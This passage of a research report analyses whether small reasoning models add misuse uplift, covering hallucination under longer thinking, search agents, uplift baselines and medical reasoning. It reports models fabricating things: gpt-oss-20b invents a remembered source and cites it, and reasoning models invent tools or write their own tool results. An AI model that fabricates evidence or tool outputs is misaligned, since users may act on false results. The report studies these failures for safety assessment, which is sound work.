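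Li and Ng also showed that developers can reduce the problem. They used reinforcement learning to train the general Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematics and on questions with matching Wikipedia passages. They rewarded correct final answers and each reasoning sentence that the passages supported, and penalised each sentence that the passages contradicted. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH. A small model can therefore learn to reason better while inventing less, at least on the kinds of questions it trained on.

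A model's hallucination rate depends on the prompt as well as on its training. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". Under that instruction, with thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B answered 3.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 30.0% wrongly, and declined the rest. Without the instruction, its hallucination rate exceeded 90%. The 91.4% hallucination rate for gpt-oss-20b therefore can't be compared with rates other teams measured under different prompts. SimpleQA accuracy varies less with the prompt, because a model can't raise it much by guessing.

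### Why thinking cannot add facts

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a model can't think its way to a fact it doesn't have. It covers what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Let $c$ be the question, $m$ the number of possible answers, and $A$ the correct one. For an arbitrary fact, all $m$ answers are equally likely to someone who has seen only the question, and the answers to other questions give no clue.

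Let $\hat p$ be the trained model, $T$ the full transcript of everything it writes while working on the question, and $\hat R$ the answer it finally gives. These form a chain:

$$A \rightarrow \hat p \rightarrow T \rightarrow \hat R$$

A fact, such as someone's birthday, influences the model during training, if it appears in the training text at all. The model then writes a transcript that leads to its answer, and each new token depends only on the fixed parameters, the text so far and chance. The true answer has no other way into the transcript. If the birthday were different but the model were exactly the same, it would write the same things with the same probabilities.

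The mutual information $I(A;X)$ measures, in bits, how much $X$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. A theorem called the data-processing inequality holds that a later link in such a chain can't carry more information about the first link than an earlier one does:

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

So the final answer can't contain more information about the fact than the parameters do, however long the transcript is. The same limit applies to asking the model many times and taking a vote, and to reading the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, because these methods use only information already in the model.

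A second result, Fano's inequality, turns this ceiling on information into a floor on errors. At the start the uncertainty about an arbitrary fact is $\log_2 m$ bits. After the model has answered, $\log_2 m - I(A;\hat R \mid c)$ bits remain. That remainder has two parts. There is the question of whether the answer is right, which accounts for at most 1 bit. If the answer is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, there is also the question of which other answer is correct, and this accounts for at most $\log_2 m$ bits. Hence

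$$\log_2 m - I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; 1 + P_e \log_2 m$$

Rearranging, and replacing the information in the answer with the larger or equal amount in the model, gives

$$P_e \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so $\log_2 m = 10$. However long the model thinks, its error rate is at least $1 - 1/10$, or 90%, if it holds zero bits about the fact, and at least $1 - 4/10$, or 60%, if it holds three bits.

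The true error rate is often even higher. With zero bits, the model must guess blindly among 1,024 answers and is wrong 99.9% of the time. With three bits, the error rate depends on how the knowledge is distributed. If the three bits narrow the field to 128 equally likely answers, the best guess is wrong 99.2% of the time. If the model instead has a 30% chance of having stored the complete fact and otherwise has stored nothing, it still has three bits on average, but its error rate is about 70%. Partial knowledge of many facts is therefore much less useful to a user than complete knowledge of fewer facts.

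$P_e$ counts "I don't know" as an error. The hallucination rate excludes those responses, so it equals the share of questions the model answers minus the share it answers correctly. With three bits, a model can answer at most 40% of such questions correctly, so if it answers 95% of them, it must hallucinate on at least 55%. If it answers only 30%, the bound doesn't require any hallucination. If longer thinking makes a model answer more often without improving its accuracy, its hallucination rate must rise. The bound can't show whether longer thinking has that effect, so Zhao and colleagues measured it.

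### What happens when models think for longer

The study tested 14 reasoning models, including the 7B and 14B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model distilled from R1. Without access to outside sources, the models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what ordinary users search for, and all 824 from FRAMES, which require combining several facts. One FRAMES question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers and disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300 cases.

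Many hosted models have a setting for how long they reason. The R1 students do not, so Zhao and colleagues kept them reasoning by adding "Wait" each time a student was about to stop, up to 12 times per question. This is a crude substitute for a model that can extend its own reasoning when that would help.

Accuracy stayed flat for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. The three students' accuracy rose and fell without a trend. The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens and then stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues attribute the early gain to the shortest limits cutting off the reasoning midway.

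With longer reasoning, hallucination rates changed much more than accuracy, rising for some models and falling for another. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b and by 12 points for o3-mini as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. For the 14B student, it fell by over 12 points as the average length went from 530 to 1,580 tokens. Both changes came mostly from the models answering more or less often. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer when thinking briefly. When the 14B student stopped hallucinating on a question, it switched to "I don't know" in 88.8% of cases and to the correct answer in about one in nine.

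The gpt-oss-20b transcripts show how this can happen. One question asks in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an American AI society. With little thinking, the model considered 2011 and 2012 and gave up. With a lot of thinking, it came up with 2005, invented a memory of a list on the society's website that included his name, cited that memory several times, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. On average, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at the low setting and 17% of the way through at the high one, so most of the extra thinking went into supporting a guess the model had already made.

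Voting barely improved accuracy either. As the last section described, sampling 64 answers nearly doubled the 1.5B student's score on AIME, but when Zhao and colleagues took the most common of up to 15 answers on SimpleQA, the 14B student gained about 1 point by the fifth answer and nothing after that. Its hallucination rate fell by more than 15 points, again because disagreement among the samples mostly produced "I don't know".

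Extra computing time therefore does very little to help someone get a single obscure fact from a small model. It can make some models more cautious and others more reckless. The theory also predicts the least gain for questions like these, and the student models' reasoning was short compared with reasoning on AIME problems. The tests covered only questions with short answers, so they don't show how longer thinking affects a plan or an explanation.

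### Why turning reasoning on still helps

Other experiments appear to contradict this. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Because the parameters are the same in both modes, any difference comes from the reasoning. They drew 100 answers per question in each mode, using 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as the author of a given book.

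The measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA at some values of $k$. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions require only a single fact, and multi-step questions didn't benefit more than the others, so the gain can't come mainly from breaking hard questions into easier ones.

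Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect in one number, the average relative improvement with more weight on larger $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

By this measure, the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, benefited most and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, least. The paper interprets this as a sign that weaker models know more facts that they fail to produce. If so, small models in general may know more than their scores suggest. But $\Omega$ measures relative gains, which favours models that start low. In an invented example, a rise from 5% to 10% is a 100% gain and a rise from 40% to 60% is only a 50% gain, although the second model gained four times as many questions.

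To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. They call this effect the computational buffer. The model runs its whole network again for every token, and it can use those extra passes to work towards an answer even when the words mean nothing. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and was smaller from about 4,000, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

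The other mechanism is factual priming. Writing down related facts makes the wanted one easier for a model to produce, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and got the right one. To test this across both question sets, the team extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model. Even with reasoning off, the model answered better with these facts than with meaningless filler of the same length.

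Priming also carries errors forward, because the model may invent the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of reasoning with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA, chains with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap exists because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When the team compared chains for the same question, false facts still lowered the chance of a right answer, but by much less.

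Choosing among reasoning chains can raise accuracy slightly. On the SimpleQA questions, keeping only the chains that mentioned at least one fact would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only the chains whose facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3%. But the second method requires a web search to check the facts, and someone with a web search could usually look up the answer instead.

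### How both results can hold

Reasoning can improve a model's recall without breaking the data-processing inequality. The inequality limits what the model can get out of its parameters, and a model that answers at once usually gets out less than the limit. Reasoning closes some of that gap by fixing compute-limited failures, where the fact is in the model but a direct answer misses it. Zhao and colleagues found the same thing when they turned thinking on and off. GPT-5's SimpleQA accuracy rose from 20.1% with minimal thinking to 41.4% with a modest amount. Their flat results came from adding still more thinking to models that were already thinking. By then most of the remaining failures were information-limited, and only outside information could fix them. In the same study, more thinking did raise accuracy once GPT-5 mini had a search tool.

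The R1 students always reason before they answer, so their low SimpleQA scores already include any gain from reasoning. The size of that gain in small models is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that turning thinking on did not raise SimpleQA scores for Qwen3-8B (3.8% without thinking, 3.3% with it) or Qwen3-14B (4.0% without, 3.4% with). Yao and colleagues measured a rise from 5.8% to 6.7% for Qwen3-32B. Gekhman and colleagues found a large relative gain for the same 32B model, but mostly in the chance that at least one of many answers is right.

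These results are consistent if small models know few of these facts and recall some of them unreliably. Reasoning would then make a correct answer more likely to appear at least once in 100 attempts, without making it the usual answer. That helps a user who can test each answer quickly, as with a password, but does little for one who has to trust the first reply. A difference in prompts could also explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues told the models to decline when unsure, so a model that is rarely sure would withhold some correct guesses.

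Thinking did help the small models on FRAMES, where they had to combine facts. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 8.3% to 17.0% and Qwen3-14B's from 8.6% to 18.3%. Facts such as the date of Picasso's death and the years of Pink Floyd's albums are common knowledge, so the difficulty lies in combining them. This gain matters for misuse because a plan also combines many facts. But even with thinking, both models failed more than four in five questions, and one missing fact can spoil a whole chain of reasoning.

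Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues tested hazardous facts, so applying their results to misuse takes some guesswork. How much a small model recalls probably depends on how often a fact appears in its training text. Recall of textbook biology should be closer to the TriviaQA result, where the 32B student keeps 80% of R1's score, and recall of a detail from one specialist paper closer to the SimpleQA result, where it keeps 26%. Developers can also remove facts from the training text, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the text used to train the gpt-oss models. If the filter worked, the models have almost no information about the removed facts, and longer thinking will not recover them.

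However, scientific facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A chemist who has forgotten a liquid's boiling point can estimate it from similar compounds, and a model might do the same with general knowledge left after filtering. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by describing an answer as a function of background knowledge and reasoning, and their bound applies only to the part that the model would have to remember. To find out how much of the knowledge needed for misuse a model would have to remember, researchers would need to ask it closed-book questions from the hazardous fields at several lengths of thinking. They would also need to sort the questions by whether an expert could derive the answer.

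## What changes when the facts come from outside the model?

A small model with a search tool can look up facts missing from its parameters. The error bound in the last section no longer applies, because it assumed that everything the model writes comes from its parameters. The case for worrying about small reasoning models is strongest here. Textbooks, papers and software manuals are public, so a model that can look things up needs only to read them, combine them and plan. Phone-sized models already match R1 on contest mathematics. If that skill extends to planning from documents, poor recall is a minor inconvenience for a user with an internet connection.

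Researchers have tested parts of this on harmless questions. Small models use evidence fairly well once they have it, but they are poor at finding it when the search takes many steps.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) described the idea well before R1 in *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*. Earlier studies had found that reasoning distillation works less well on tasks that need facts, and Kang and colleagues argued that a small student model cannot store the facts behind the teacher's explanations. They therefore trained the student to write the teacher's explanation from the question and passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia.

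They supported this with a theorem about a simplified prediction task. The task has $N$ reference strings of $d$ random bits each, and the learner sees $n = N$ training examples. Without outside help, any learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy must memorise on the order of $nd$ bits. If the learner can consult a collection that holds the $N$ strings and $R$ irrelevant ones, some method needs only on the order of

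$$n \log_2 (N + R)$$

bits. The saving arises because the model can store a pointer to an entry instead of the entry itself. Pointing to one article in a million takes about 20 bits, while an article of 10,000 characters takes up about 80,000 bits uncompressed.

In the experiments, a model with 250 million parameters beat models with 3 billion on questions from the US medical licensing exam and on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. The larger models had only ordinary fine-tuning, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of the passages from that of the teacher's explanations.

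Kang and colleagues also found that knowing what to search for takes some of the knowledge that the search is supposed to supply, a problem that later work shares. One of their examples describes a patient's symptoms, and answering it requires recognising the nerve disease ALS and knowing of a gene linked to it. Someone who suspects ALS can look up the gene, but searching for the symptoms returns passages that don't help. During training, Kang and colleagues searched with the teacher model's explanation, which found better passages than searching with the question. No explanation exists when a user asks a new question, so they trained a second model to move the most useful results to the top.

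Later researchers turned to search agents, models that send a query and use the results to choose the next one. In 2025, some of the same team published a method for distilling a large agent's whole record of searches and code into a small model.

### Thinking with and without a search tool

In the theorem, irrelevant documents matter little because $R$ appears only inside a logarithm. They matter more in real searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on hard searches, using questions from an earlier set designed to be difficult for people as well as models. A typical question lists several characteristics, and the agent must find the one person or thing that fits them all. Every agent searches the same 100,195 documents. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking that the documents support an answer to each of the 830 questions. On average, each question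 has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 that look relevant but don't contain it.

Zhao and colleagues used this test to separate compute-limited failures from information-limited ones, running GPT-5 mini at several lengths of thinking with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Among the questions it chose to answer, the share it got wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, longer thinking used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but did not improve accuracy, and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points. More thinking therefore helps again once the model can look up facts, partly because an agent that works for longer can also search more.

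People can't download GPT-5 mini, however, so its result is a poor guide to what a small open model can do. Open models of 32 billion parameters score much lower. Search-R1, a Qwen-based model that other researchers trained specifically to search, answered 3.9% of the questions when Chen and colleagues gave it a simple keyword search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with the same tool.

Reading the evidence is a much smaller obstacle than finding it. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the evidence for each question, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 93.5%. So a model small enough to run on a laptop can usually combine clues from half a dozen documents if someone else has found them.

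The quality of the search tool also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that compares the meanings of texts, GPT-5's score rose to 70.1% with slightly fewer searches, and GPT-4.1's rose from 14.6% to 35.4%.

### Search agents small enough for a phone

SimpleQA tests easier lookups, because its questions usually name the thing to look up. The *Jan-nano Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 83.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model with search tools. The small models in the last section scored between 3% and 9% without tools. The 83.2% score comes from the model's own developers, but the gap is so large that search can almost certainly make up for poor recall of single facts.

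Questions that combine facts are harder. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that search agents with under 4 billion parameters search less than large models. They had expected the small models to search more, since those models know less. The small models often guessed from memory, and some struggled with the format for calling the search tool. Training a 1.7B model on a 32B model's successful searches helped only modestly. The 32B model often relied on facts it already knew, and the 1.7B model copied the habit without knowing the facts.

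Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples in which the teacher looked everything up. The table shows the percentage overlap between each model's answers and the correct ones. HotpotQA and Bamboogle questions require linking a few facts. FRAMES is the test with the Pink Floyd question from the last section, but here the models take it with a search tool.

| Search agent | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | FRAMES | BrowseComp-Plus |
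|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extra training | 42.3 | 50.6 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught always to search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 58.2 | 71.5 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 60.3 | 73.1 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

On the two easier tests, the phone-sized model scores within 3 points of a model almost 20 times its size. On BrowseComp-Plus it scores less than half as high as the larger model, and adding the always-search rule doesn't improve on ordinary distillation. The rule makes the model search, but it doesn't train it to find other queries when the obvious ones fail.

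Small models are also bad at telling when they can skip a search. Liu and colleagues had their agents answer from memory on the 5% of queries where the agents were most confident. The 32B model lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA and the trained 1.7B model lost 4.8.

To test whether reading was the problem, Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the 32B model had answered correctly and gave the 1.7B model the evidence that the larger model had retrieved. The small model got 74.7% of them right, compared with 47.9% when it searched for itself after ordinary distillation. Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. The two figures come from different questions, though, and the 926 include only questions that the larger model could solve. The small model also got about a quarter of them wrong even with that evidence. Some of those failures may reflect facts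 that the 32B model had supplied from memory, but others are probably failures to read or reason. A language model also condensed the search results before the agents saw them, so the scores may overstate how well a 1.7B model handles full web pages.

A second team got similarly low scores on hard searches. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method for training search agents with feedback on whole attempts. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's exact-match accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%.

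These agents' low scores may not last, because the agents start from Qwen models that are one or two generations old, and newer compact models reason much better. Developers now train models small enough to run on a phone for this kind of work. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes training Gemma 4 E4B further to use tools over several turns and keep its answers faithful to the supplied text. NVIDIA reports that the resulting model has a higher average score across 21 benchmarks than Gemma 4 E4B or Qwen3.5-4B, but that average doesn't show how well the model handles a long search.

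### What tools add to gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to browse the web and run Python code, and tested them with and without tools. The scores below are for the longest reasoning setting. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields.

| Test | 20b, no tools | 20b, tools | 120b, no tools | 120b, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 98.7 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
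| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 2230 | 2516 | 2463 | 2622 |

With tools, the 20b model scores higher than the unaided 120b model on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, tools close only about a third of the gap between the 20b model and the unaided 120b model. OpenAI's table doesn't separate the effect of search from that of code. The gains on AIME and Codeforces presumably come from running code, because those problems require few outside facts.

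The small gain on GPQA fits the benchmark's design, since its questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. A search supplies individual facts, but answering a GPQA question also takes the background to see which facts apply. In this respect, planning an unfamiliar experiment is probably more like answering GPQA questions than SimpleQA questions.

The 20b model also does worse than the 120b model on work that needs a sequence of tool calls. On the retail part of τ-Bench, where a model handles customer requests by calling functions, the 20b model scored 54.8% and the 120b model 67.8%.

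Filtering the training data before release also gives limited protection, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information supplied in their context.

### Invented tools and results

An agent calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. A separate program runs the request and returns the result. A reasoning model sometimes invents a tool it doesn't have, or writes the result itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on tasks built around 296 tools, such as a tool that finds a restaurant's address. Each task needs its own tool, which the test withholds, so the only correct response is to admit that the task is impossible. The model has no tools in one setting and a single irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. DeepSeek-R1 judged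 the responses.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Invented, no tool available | Invented, irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → 7B R1 student | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → 8B R1 student | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct → thinking version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
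| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |

When no tool is available, the 7B student invents tools or results more than four times as often as R1. As in the truthfulness tests, neither Instruct model is the student's starting point, so some of the increase may come from differences that existed before distillation.

Other experiments in the paper do point to reasoning training as a cause. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without tools, also made it invent tools more often. Yin and colleagues then trained the same model to use tools, once with a written reasoning step before each call and once without. When no tool was available, the rate of invention rose from 34.8% before this training to 41.4% without the reasoning step and 90.2% with it. The version that reasoned also learned the task much better, which could explain part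 of the gap. On a separate test, that version also became better at using tools that do exist.

Further training on examples of honest refusals cut the 90.2% rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

For a user with a working search tool, these figures overstate the problem, because both settings leave out the tool the model needs. The figures matter more when a task needs a tool the user hasn't connected, such as a specialist database. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the program running the model returns an error, and the user can see that something went wrong. If the model makes up the result instead, a user who doesn't know enough to check it may build the rest of a plan on it. Yin and colleagues tested only single steps, and such mistakes could add up over a longer task.

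The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that small models do not necessarily have this weakness. Qwen3-8B rarely invents a tool when it has none, even with thinking on, although it still misuses irrelevant tools more than half the time.

### Wrong sources and unwritten facts

Search results can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, which assumes that the retrieved text is accurate. When they replaced 10% of the search results with failures, the ordinary small agents lost 12.1 points, while the agents they had taught always to search lost about 2. That test doesn't show how the agents handle pages with confident mistakes, which are harder to notice than failed searches.

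A small model is poorly equipped to spot false information in the pages it retrieves. People often judge a doubtful page by whether it fits what they already know, and a model that knows little has less to compare it with. Training the model to always trust search over its own memory reduces guessing but may also make it more vulnerable to bad pages. It could compare several sources, which takes more reasoning than recall, but this fails when the sources copy one another. BrowseComp-Plus doesn't test how well a model spots false information, because its distracting documents are irrelevant and not necessarily false.

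Some facts have never been written down, so a search tool can't supply them, however well the model reads. OpenAI tested its models' tacit knowledge in biology with questions meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. Answering one would mean tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers or knowing people who do the work. Software is a partial exception, because a running system reports some of its errors to the user.

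### Why the baseline is a person with the same search engine

An open-book score gives the model credit for what the search engine found. The gain that benchmarks usually report is

$$G = S(\text{model with search}) - S(\text{model alone})$$

where $S$ is the score on the test. It measures how much search helps the model. Uplift compares two people who can both search, only one of whom has the model, so $G$ can be large when uplift is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 5% of a set of factual questions alone and 83% with search, while a person with the same search engine finds 90%. $G$ is 78 points, but the model has told the person almost nothing they couldn't have found. Uplift can even be negative, if people accept a model's invented answer when they would otherwise have kept looking.

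In an uplift trial, the group with the model and the control group also need the same search tool. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and GPT-4.1's by 21 just by giving them a better one. If only the group with the model had the better tool, the resulting gain would look like uplift from the model.

A novice often doesn't know what to look up, and small search agents are also worst at this. Small models do much better when a trained person gives them the right documents, but that person could usually read the documents without help. For trained people, the main benefit is likely to be speed, since a model can go through a hundred papers in the time it takes a person to read one. A trial would miss that benefit if it had no time limit and exaggerate it if the limit were very short.

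## Does reasoning learned on mathematics carry over to biology and medicine?

The R1 students learned to reason from text that was 92% mathematics and code. In troubleshooting a biology experiment, nearly every step of reasoning depends on a fact about living things. Medicine is the best-studied stand-in because medical exams supply thousands of public questions with agreed answers. The small R1 students do badly on these questions, and they lose more of R1's ability on multi-step cases than on single facts. Part (a) of the hypothesis predicts the opposite, although missing facts could explain much of this pattern.

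### Where a medical question needs a fact and where it needs inference

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, reprint an exam question about a 47-year-old woman with three weeks of thirst and frequent urination. Her blood glucose is 215 mg/dL. The question asks which of four tests should screen her for nephropathy, or kidney damage: creatinine clearance, an oral glucose tolerance test, the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, or haemoglobin A1c. A full solution has four steps:

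1. Her symptoms and a glucose level above 200 mean that she has diabetes. The threshold is a fact, and comparing 215 with it is inference.
2. Diabetes can damage the kidneys. This is a fact.
3. Kidneys damaged by diabetes usually leak albumin, a blood protein, before they filter less well. This is also a fact.
4. The best early test therefore looks for albumin in the urine. This is inference from step 3.

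The glucose tolerance test and haemoglobin A1c both measure blood sugar, so ruling them out takes little knowledge. Choosing between the other two requires the fact in step 3. A model that has memorised which test doctors use for this purpose can answer without using the patient's story.

Calculations separate the two kinds of step more clearly. MedCalc-Bench, the test used in *MedCalc-R1* (2026), assesses whether a model recalls the right formula, finds the right numbers in a patient's notes and does the arithmetic. A common formula for creatinine clearance in men is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × blood creatinine). For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 2.0 mg/dL, this gives 80 × 72 / 144, or 40 mL per minute. The model only has to remember the formula, and if the user supplies it, the rest is school mathematics.

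### Scoring facts and progress separately

In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025), a team from UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University tried to measure knowledge and reasoning in models' chains of thought. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into steps, then gave the steps two scores.

The Knowledge Index measures factual accuracy. For each step, GPT-4o turns the medical claim into a question, retrieves the answer from a database of medical textbooks and judges whether the step agrees with it. The index is the share of steps that agree.

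Information Gain measures how far the steps move towards the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $s_1, \dots, s_t$ the steps, and $A^*$ the correct answer, which is $N$ tokens long. After each step $i$, a separate model (Qwen2.5-7B without further training) gives the probability of the correct answer:

$$P_i = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(A^*_j \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

The team converts this probability into perplexity, which is low when the model finds the answer unsurprising. By the usual definition, $\text{PPL}_i = P_i^{-1/N}$. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

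$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The second equality holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The score therefore depends only on where the reasoning starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. If two models lower the perplexity from 10 to 2, the one that takes four steps scores 2 and the one that takes eight scores 1, even if every step is sound. Information Gain also partly reflects knowledge, since stating a relevant fact makes the right answer more likely. It is better read as a measure of efficient progress than of logic.

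The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, the R1 student and the general Qwen2.5-7B, on about 40,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. They then trained a version of each further with reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over five medical tests.

| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy | Information Gain | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B R1 student | Fine-tuning | 38.1 | 2.25 | 56.5 |
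| 7B R1 student | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 2.31 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 2.35 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 2.35 | 64.2 |

(The paper's text gives 54.1 for the last accuracy figure, but the five test scores average 60.0.)

The student's existing reasoning ability did not help it learn medicine. After the same fine-tuning, it was 15 points behind the general model, and reinforcement learning widened the gap to 29 points. The team concludes that the general reasoning ability of R1-distilled models doesn't transfer well to medicine, and suggests that the medical material conflicted with what the student had learned from mathematics and code.

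A simpler explanation is that the 7B student may have had less medical knowledge before DeepSeek distilled anything into it. The team treats the two models as sharing a backbone, but the student began as a mathematics specialist. The medical fine-tuning also capped each example at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that usually writes long solutions. So the experiment shows that this student is a poor base for a medical model, but it is weaker evidence about distillation in general.

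The scores suggest that the student lacked knowledge more than reasoning skill. It trailed by 7 to 10 points on the Knowledge Index and by 4% or less on Information Gain. Across tests, the Knowledge Index also tracked accuracy more closely than Information Gain did, although the team compared only a handful of models, all of the same size. In one of the paper's examples, however, the student stated only correct facts but chose the wrong eye drug, never considering a second one with fewer side effects.

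Reinforcement learning alone raised the general model's Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 60.2, although its clinical training questions came with correct answers but no worked reasoning. The team attributes this to the model dropping lines of reasoning that contain false facts. If so, some of its earlier errors came from a lack of compute.

### Sorting questions into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy

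Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions, rather than the answers, into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy groups. A knowledge-heavy question needs one fact, such as which element causes a certain livestock disease, while a reasoning-heavy question requires combining several findings, such as diagnosing a newborn from a scan, a blood test and marks on the skin.

Researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict whether a question is reasoning-heavy, using 2,450 questions that the writers of the medical test MedXpertQA had labelled. The trained model then sorted 12,609 questions from 11 tests and classed 32.8% as reasoning-heavy.

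On 100 questions held out of its training, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time. Two medically trained annotators matched them 79% of the time and disagreed with each other on 18 of the 100. A rule based only on the number of words in the question matched 72%. The classifier is about as good as a person at a task on which people often disagree, and it probably relies partly on length. Its labels are good enough for averages over thousands of questions but unreliable for any single one. For example, it labelled the kidney question reasoning-heavy, presumably because of the long patient story, while the expert labelled it knowledge-heavy because one remembered fact answers it.

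Thapa and colleagues report that models do worse on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. R1 scored 64.3% on the former and 75.3% on the latter. This gap comes from one very hard test, MedXpertQA, on which R1 scored 36%. It supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Without it, R1 does better on reasoning-heavy questions (84%) than on knowledge-heavy ones (79%).

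### What the small students lose

Comparing the students with R1 on the same questions avoids most of that problem. Thapa and colleagues published scores for four R1 students on each test, and the figures below are averages weighted by the number of questions in each test. The last two rows show ordinary instruction-tuned models prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Share of R1's score | Reasoning-heavy | Share of R1's score |
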